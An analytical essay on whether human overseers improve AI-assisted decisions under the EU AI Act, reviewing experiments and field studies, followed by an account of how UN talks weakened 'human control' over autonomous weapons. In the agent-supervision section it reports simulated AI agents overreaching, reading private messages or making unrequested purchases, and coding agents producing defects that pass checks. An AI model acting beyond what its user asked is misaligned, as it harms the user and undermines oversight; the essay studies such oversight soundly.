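
The AI Act permits high-risk systems on condition that people can effectively oversee them, so the value of this duty depends on how overseers affect decisions. If they improve decisions, the civilian version of human control has substance, although it is not what Article 36 asked for. Critics have a stronger case that the law replaced control with paperwork if overseers make no difference or do harm. Green thought in 2021 that experiments had already shown that overseers fail to improve decisions. Researchers have since tested more professionals in more realistic jobs, with more mixed results.

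### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment on this question (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of twelve pairs. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game, so the researchers knew how good each choice was. The professionals earned a few euros, depending on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

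About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favoring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade. Participants could ignore the AI's recommendation. The overseers in the last group therefore had much of what Article 14 requires, including a warning, an explanation and the power to override.

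In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one. They did not follow either very often, and even when one applicant's grade was two points better, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But this was enough to change who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favored women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' own prejudices affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

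Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a biased AI. This is right, but it does not mean that the overseers were useless. The experiment compares people who have an AI with people who don't, whereas the AI Act adds people to a system that an agency is going to use anyway. Left alone, the generic AI would have picked the better-graded applicant every time. People who followed it only a little more than half the time presumably weakened its bias while adding their own. (They also paid for their independence, since most would have earned more by following either AI. The AI had learned from the same pool of applicants, though, which may have flattered it.)

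Afterward, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override and disliked never finding out whether a decision had been correct.

Other people have followed AI suggestions more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with suggestions from a simulated AI, and their choices reflected its racial bias. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason, based on the files, to disagree with the AI.

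### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent can take dozens of small actions in one task, and a common safeguard is to ask the user's permission before each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this safeguard with 1,053 paid professional testers using the company's programming agent. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

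Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. That may explain why they caught so little overall, but it does not easily explain the decline, since their stakes were the same throughout.

Real users of the tool approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without thinking. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval. Some of these users have probably changed their minds about what they want. Even so, people seem to think harder about one substantial decision than about a long series of small ones. If commanders are similar, which a study of programmers cannot show, they would consider the fiftieth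 approval in a week of strikes less carefully than the first.

Laypeople did better in a simulation with fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through an imaginary day of email, travel and shopping. The agent tried to take 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

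Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This resembles the control in advance that defenders of the wider concept favor, but it worked worse, blocking about 20 percentage points less overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. They felt no less in control than the people who had blocked more. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is less certain than it would be in a fully randomized trial.

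Programmers' confidence was an equally poor guide to whether their code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In three other user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) likewise found that people who read a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

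### A thousand cases

An overseer's catch rate is not enough to judge whether oversight reduces errors, because she may also overturn correct results. In a hypothetical example, a benefits tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker reviews every case. She corrects 40 percent of the errors, leaving 30, but also overturns 5 percent of the 950 correct results, adding 47.5 errors. The total rises from 50 to about 78.

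If *c* is the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct results she overturns, her review reduces the total only when

50*c* > 950*f*, or *c* > 19*f*

If she overturned 5 percent of the correct results, she would have to catch more than 95 percent of the errors. If she caught 40 percent of the errors, she would have to overturn fewer than about 2.1 percent of the correct results. The last row of the table uses the rates from Yan's group that approved every action.

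| Overseer | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 40%, overturns 5% | 20 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Catches 40%, overturns 2% | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Catches 95%, overturns 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50 |
| Catches 59.6%, overturns 5.9% | 29.8 | 56 | 76 |

Yan's participants would make the benefits tool worse, yet they roughly halved the errors in their own task, from 7 per person to about 3.5. The difference is that 39 percent of the agent's actions were wrong, compared with 5 percent of the tool's results. An overseer who catches 40 percent and overturns 5 percent breaks even when the machine is wrong in one case out of nine. If the machine improves beyond that and she does not, she starts to do net harm. (Her rates would probably change too, since people look less carefully for errors they seldom find.)

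Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, but often they aren't. If the tool's 50 errors are refusals that make families lose their homes, and the reviewer's are mostly small overpayments, the review may be worthwhile. In the first example, it reduces total harm once a machine error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as one of hers. She could also review fewer cases. Suppose the tool can pick out 200 doubtful cases that contain 40 of its 50 errors. At the same rates, she would correct 16 of those errors and introduce 8 new ones, leaving 42 in total. Requiring a person to review every case sounds stricter but would leave more errors in this example.

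### What the pooled experiments compare

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two did alone. Performance fell in tasks that required a decision but improved in tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to fall when the AI was better than the person and to improve when it was not. Wilson and colleagues note that improving a model may therefore make joint decisions worse, which also follows from the arithmetic above.

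The update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 1,955 comparisons and finds that people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. But the combination still does worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 2024. The results vary widely across studies, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office.

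The shortfall also overstates the case against overseers. If a person alone would do better than the machine, the two together can do worse than the person and still improve on the machine, which is the purpose of an oversight duty. Only 171 of the comparisons in *AutoAnalysis*, fewer than one in ten, include the AI working alone. Most of this research tests whether AI helps people, rather than whether adding a person improves on the AI, which is the relevant question for the law.

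### Judges and social workers

Courts provide the best field data on overrides, because American bail judges often see an algorithm's recommendation and may reject it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Judges there often departed from the recommendations, rejecting 12 percent of those to release a defendant and 54 percent of those to detain one, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

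The judges' overrides mostly led to worse outcomes. Angelova and colleagues compared the people each judge released with those the algorithm would have released, keeping the total number of releases the same. The rate of misconduct, meaning missing court or being rearrested, was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. Nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Some judges became harsher toward defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had committed a violent crime.

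The remaining tenth of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, but seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The study covers one city and relies on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released. It also measures judges' performance only by defendants' misconduct, although Angelova and colleagues argue that preventing misconduct is the only goal the law gives bail judges.

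Algorithms may not help judges much either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes a randomized trial in which judges who saw a risk assessment followed it 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not change significantly. Recommendations can also change decisions for reasons other than the information they provide. In a natural experiment, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow the algorithm get less blame if the defendant reoffends.

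The most encouraging result comes from a randomized trial in child protection, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial had 4,681 observations and took place in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent among those children, although the teams investigated no more families than before. The workers did not simply target families with high scores, and their notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss recent changes in the family.

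The trial randomized access to the score, so it shows that the tool helped the workers. It is less certain whether the workers improved on the tool, because the county could not lawfully let the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills estimate from the data that the algorithm would have done worse without the workers. If so, human oversight improved decisions, as legislators hope it will, in an office somewhat like a benefits agency.

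### What helps overseers, and what the law requires

The social workers and the best judges had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not, because the researchers had deliberately given the AI and the people the same few facts. Someone who disagreed with a grade therefore had little basis for doing so except taste. Independent information is probably the best-supported condition for good oversight, but it is the one the AI Act covers least. Article 14 is about understanding the system and its output, and it does not require the overseer to have any other source of facts about the person whose case she is deciding.

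Even overseers with good information may miss errors if they see the machine's suggestion before forming their own opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. They could see the whole image, along with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The suggestions were fake and wrong unusually often, so the effect may be smaller in real clinics. Having overseers record their own opinion first would address this problem directly, but the Act does not require it.

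The time people spend on each case seems to affect whether they catch errors. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. But fixing a defect takes time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them fix the defects they missed. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that the number of decisions in a row matters too. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers but sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases.

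The main older study relevant to training is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), which gave a target identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it. The tendency to defer leveled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public rather than soldiers, and the study did not randomly assign their knowledge of AI, so it does not show what a training course would do. It does raise the possibility that a short course would lead people who distrust AI to defer to it.

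More recent work suggests that the subject of the training matters. Among the programmers, those more skilled in the programming language found more defects, from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A caseworker may therefore need to know housing law more than machine learning. The competence and training that Article 26 requires could cover either subject.

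Feedback might help as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the data of Vaccaro and colleagues and found that people and AI performed better together where people learned how their decisions had turned out and saw the AI's explanations. The programmers fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51 percent in the second, but by then they had also had more practice. However, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of experience, and argues that the law should therefore require tests of oversight. The Act does not require anyone to tell caseworkers which of their overrides were mistakes.

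Authority to refuse is necessary but not enough, since the bail judges had complete authority and most of them used it badly. Outside pressure did not help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. In an ordinary office, the problem may instead be that people don't use the authority they have. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed had the power to override but did not want to go against their employer, and writing that power into their job descriptions would not necessarily change that.

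The Act names competence, training, authority and support, but not independent information, the order in which overseers see things, or feedback. A regulator could read some of the missing conditions into the word "effectively". Otherwise, an agency could arguably comply by using overseers who see only the score and the data behind it, and the experiments give little reason to expect much from such overseers.

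### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare organizations before and after an oversight duty took effect. The evidence above concerns people who had the chance to oversee a system, and none of it measures what happens when a law requires their employer to arrange oversight. The duty might lead agencies to hire more caseworkers, or to buy tools they would otherwise have avoided, and an experiment with individual overseers cannot detect either effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research more generally for consisting mostly of artificial tasks and theory. The survey of overseers that Wilson and colleagues plan would help, but it would have no baseline from before the duty took effect.

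The EU's postponement makes such a comparison possible. Agencies with unchanged tools from before December 2027 have until August 2030 to comply, while agencies that buy newer tools must comply at once. Researchers could compare the two groups' error rates over time. Agencies that buy early may be better or worse run than the others, so researchers would also need each group's earlier error rates. To get them, they would have to recheck a sample of decisions now, including those that caseworkers did not change. South Korea's duties are already in effect and the American memorandum's deadline has passed, so a study in either country would depend on whether agencies happened to keep records from before then.

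## Whether the weapons talks moved toward compliance on their own

The AI Act does not apply to weapons, yet diplomats softened the demand for human control in talks about weapons. An explanation based on civilian law has to account for this. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 30 days of formal meetings on a common text about autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a sentence. If governments weakened the text for their own military reasons, the spread of the phrase "human control" into civilian law cannot be the whole cause.

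### From a prohibition to a list of measures

In November 2024, the draft still had the same form as Article 36's demand. It prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page that follows the talks. The term "context-appropriate" left open how much control was required.

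In 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations what the qualifier meant. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, lists his questions. He asked whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

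The draft of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer prohibited weapons that lack human control. It stated that context-appropriate human judgment and control "is needed" to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful, and that states "should" ensure it through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
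- a bar on significant changes to the mission by the weapon itself
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects

Some prohibitions remained, but most restated existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The one closest to a rule about control forbade the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". A commander who could not tell what the munition over the road might hit would not be allowed to launch it. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes an earlier list of possible points of consensus that already called it unlawful to use weapons whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires.

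The drafts that followed were weaker on some points but stronger on others. The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation in January 2026 noted that agreed language on this was missing. By July, according to the ICRC, the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. But it no longer included the restriction to military objects.

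The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, and Robert in den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. The last column of the table is based on his presentation, as recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| | Draft of December 2025 | Draft report of July 2026 | Adopted report, as the chair summarized it |
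|---|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Yes | Yes | Not in the summary |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Yes | Yes | Not in the summary |
| Restriction to military objects | Yes | No | Not in the summary |
| Predictability and explainability | No | Yes | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
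| Life-cycle measures, such as testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A short speech can leave things out, so the gaps in the last column do not prove that the group deleted those provisions. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the final text lacked "important paragraphs", but it did not name them. The paragraph numbering slightly supports this complaint. Delegates were discussing legal reviews of weapons as paragraph 39 on September 2, but Türkiye referred to them as paragraph 37 two days later, so In den Bosch must have cut or merged something earlier in the text.

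The evidence for deletion is strongest for the limit on engagements, because he had proposed deleting it himself three days before the group adopted the report. The diplomats' statements leave it unclear whether the ban on unforeseeable effects survived. His summary suggests a weaker predictability requirement than the one in the July draft, since someone can understand how a die works without being able to predict the next throw.

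### What the final text counts as an autonomous weapon

The adopted definition also affects how much a person has to decide. It covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

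In den Bosch explained the definition for the record before the group adopted the report, according to a United Nations transcript of September 4. A weapon apparently falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out the specific group of targets it is sent against, such as one particular formation. The definition covers weapons that select targets within a category. The munition that searches for any radar on the road is therefore an autonomous weapon, while one that a commander sends against a convoy she has identified may not be. This keeps part of the original idea, because the definition depends on whether a person chose the targets.

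Sari is more concerned about the word "capable". In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, software elsewhere may check it and a third device may fire, and the combination can change from one strike to the next. Read literally, the definition could cover any component able to contribute to a strike. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. Such a review concerns what the equipment can do, not whether a particular attack should go ahead.

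### The order of the words

On September 1, in den Bosch proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". People could exercise this control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), an automatic transcript of that afternoon's debate, contains the governments' reasons for and against the change.

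Israel supported the new order. It had objected to the old phrase because some might read it as requiring "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel argued again that people already exercise judgment when they design a weapon and plan its use. The United Kingdom's reason was broader. Its delegate thought that a focus on "a single point in the lifecycle" would miss some of the many arrangements through which armed forces control their people and equipment. She described human mechanisms of control as only one part of what compliance with IHL may require.

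Pakistan objected that if "human" applies only to judgment, readers could conclude that a machine may control itself. That concern was plausible, since Finland noted later that afternoon that every weapon has a point of no return for its operator, and that with autonomous weapons the "self-control of the system can abort the attack". A munition that turns away when it detects a school bus may well save lives, but no person is controlling it at that moment. Roff and Moyes had already allowed in 2016 that one system might intervene in another, so the ambiguity predates the new word order.

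The old phrase, "human judgment and control", was already less than several governments had wanted. Belgium recalled that it and many others had first asked for "meaningful human control" and had accepted the old phrase as a compromise. Norway called the phrase "a major concession". Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement to the group, asked it to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

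China also preferred the old order and wanted human control at the core of the provision. But it asked the group to keep only one of the limits on scale, the limit on types of targets, which would have removed the limits on duration and area. So a government's wording is a poor guide to how much control it would accept in practice.

### Control during an attack or before it

Ireland proposed stricter wording that would require people, however they exercised control, to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defense, where a threat may arrive within seconds.

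Norway's answer seems right. It read the Irish wording to mean that whenever the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. The wording would therefore impose no requirement on a gun crew in the seconds it has to stop a missile, but it would apply to a munition that circles long enough for the road to fill with civilians. Norway offered to make this explicit by mentioning reassessment "required by changing circumstances".

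Pakistan traced a weakness in the chair's sentence to the words "provided they determine". Suppose a commander studies a road in the morning, concludes in good faith that any strike there will be lawful, and launches a munition that she cannot recall. At noon a market opens beside the road. Her morning assessment would arguably still satisfy the chair's requirement, even though she could not respond to the change. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Critics of civilian oversight make almost the same complaint, that a record of somebody's review can take the place of control.

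Israel wanted to weaken the sentence further by removing the human determination. Under its version, control could be direct or indirect, "provided that the use of [lethal autonomous weapon systems] will comply with applicable IHL". It is hard to see what human control would then add to the law, since IHL already forbids attacks that do not comply with it, and an attack that does comply would meet the condition however little anyone controlled it.

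Israel accepted this consequence, since it regards control and judgment as possible means of complying with IHL, not as a separate rule. Australia took the same view. Türkiye went further, stating for the record when it agreed to the final text that "must" only reflects obligations each state already has and that the references to control create no new standard.

The ICRC agreed with these governments that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, and it did not claim to be proposing a new rule. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". It shared New Zealand's concern that people should have to act on their determinations. Control over an individual attack can therefore be indirect. The original demand for human control loses its content when an earlier assessment is enough and nobody has to be able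 to act on a later one.

### Requirements or options

The governments also disagreed about whether the control measures were obligatory. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Sri Lanka warned that armed forces could invoke "operational context" to lower the threshold whenever they liked. Panama reminded the group that human control was the reason the group existed, and argued that without such control nobody could establish who was responsible for a war crime.

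Canada, Israel and Australia refused to treat every measure as a requirement in every situation. Norway, which wanted strong measures, praised the chair's opening words because they left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. The vagueness may have helped the negotiators, but a commander can't tell from the wording whether she has to be able to switch her weapon off.

The ICRC had a good reply to governments that wanted flexibility. None of the measures sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum area or flight time, so states could treat all of them as required and still adapt each one to the circumstances.

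The United States considered three of the measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It would require others, such as monitoring a weapon or canceling an engagement, only "to the extent feasible". But the American position was stricter than the draft's on one point. The draft stated that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the United States objected that people must limit them where IHL requires it.

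Of the measures in the December draft, the limit on engagements preserved the most of what Article 36 asked for in 2013. Norway said it was meant to ensure that somebody renews the authorization after a certain number of strikes. In the earlier example of a commander who authorizes fifty strikes on Monday, a limit of five would require ten authorizations spread over the week, each based on newer information. Nigeria called the limit "a concrete and important operational safeguard" and wanted it restored, as did the ICRC and Norway, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" covers the number of engagements, so a state could still set such a limit for itself, but the term does not require it to.

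The chair's text let a weapon change its mission substantially if a human authorized the change. Belgium feared that this human might be an employee of the manufacturer, and asked that the authorization come from someone operating the system. The AI Act deliberately gives many of its duties to the company that builds a system. In war, the same arrangement could let someone far from the fighting approve a new target area.

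### Borrowed or parallel

By December 2025, the weapons draft had a good deal in common with civilian compliance rules.

| | Weapons draft of December 2025 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluation, including realistic simulations | Tests against thresholds that the provider sets |
| Training | For operators and the chain of command | For the people who oversee the system |
| Automation bias | Measures to prevent and reduce it | Design that helps overseers stay aware of it |
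| Later changes | Review of modifications with a significant impact | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| Life cycle | Human judgment and control throughout | Risk management throughout |
| Incidents | Internal investigation and reporting | Reports of serious incidents |

The weapons draft had the weaker enforcement of the two. Each state would review its own weapons, much as the maker of a benefits tool assesses its own product, but no regulator could demand the documentation or impose a fine.

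The AI Act is probably not the source of most of these features, since the European Commission did not propose it until 2021. The eleven guiding principles that the GGE agreed in 2019 already called for legal reviews of new weapons, responsibility across a weapon's life cycle, and risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required realistic testing and trained operators since 2012. In September 2026, the United States still cited the GGE's 2019 report when it proposed that people should be able to intervene where feasible.

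The idea of automation bias is more likely to have been borrowed, because the Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned it years before the December draft did. But psychologists were studying the problem in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, so both references could have come from that research.

The words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" in the draft also have a nearer source than the AI Act. According to a United Nations transcript of the September 2 debate, the British delegate said that none of them has a distinct legal meaning, but that they are common technical terms in "various multilateral and national statements on responsible use". She explained that tracing an AI system means reconstructing its data and the logic behind its outputs, not identifying who has to answer for it. By that definition, the word "traceable" in the draft does not guarantee accountability.

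She did not name the statements, but two military initiatives fit her description. The first is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. The second is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched at the first summit. The declaration is not binding and covers military AI in general, not just weapons. Its final version calls for testing across a system's life cycle, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. All three appear in some form in the GGE's December draft.

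A Dutch ambassador chaired the GGE the year after the first summit, and many of the same governments took part in both processes. This does not prove that anyone copied the declaration, but it does give the declaration a more direct connection to the weapons talks than the AI Act had. That matters for the charge of dilution, because the compliance vocabulary may have come from defense ministries that wanted to show they use AI responsibly rather than from a law about benefits offices and hiring tools.

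The governments' positions also suggest that the talks moved toward compliance on their own. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, all EU members, were among those that pressed for stronger wording, while Israel, Russia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United States, none of them EU members, resisted it on different points. If the AI Act had led diplomats to accept less, one would expect EU members to have led the softening. Some did accept the chair's new phrase, including Denmark and Finland. Governments mostly gave military or legal reasons, which they would have had without the AI Act: air defense, the feasibility of intervening, and unwillingness to take on duties beyond existing IHL.

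Civilian law did come up in Geneva, at a lunchtime event on September 1. The event, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), compared the AI Act with South Korea's AI law to examine how states could put "human judgment and control" into practice. Its title included the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The organizers were the group PEACEMOMO and a German political foundation, not governments. The event took place more than eight months after the December draft, so it cannot have shaped that text, though comparisons like this could influence the next two years of work.

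### Two more years

At the preparatory meeting in September, governments were far apart on what to do with the text. Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of human control to each state, and hoped the GGE would remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that more discussion would solve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

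On November 21 the Review Conference agreed to two more years of drafting and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, which gave neither side quite what it wanted. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 governments in favor of a binding instrument.

This can reasonably be seen as progress. The group's earlier drafts had no standing until everyone agreed to all of them, and now China, Israel, Russia and the United States have accepted a definition of autonomous weapons and a requirement of control and human judgment. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating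 a treaty.

Others regard it as a retreat. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* in the Spanish newspaper Público, describes a UN text that defines autonomous weapons but dilutes control over them. The drafts support this view on the point that mattered most to Article 36. In 2024, human control was a condition for using the weapon at all. By the end of 2025, states were to ensure human control through measures suited to the context, and in 2026 the chair proposed dropping the measure that would have made a weapon wait for a new decision.

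The consensus rule partly explains this. Governments that want a binding treaty need the agreement of those that do not, so the final wording reflects what the most reluctant states will accept more than what most states want. Making the treaty binding would not by itself restore the original demand. A treaty that required only "control and human judgment" could still let a commander send out a weapon for a week on one assessment, unless it also limited how many strikes the weapon could carry out before someone had to decide again.
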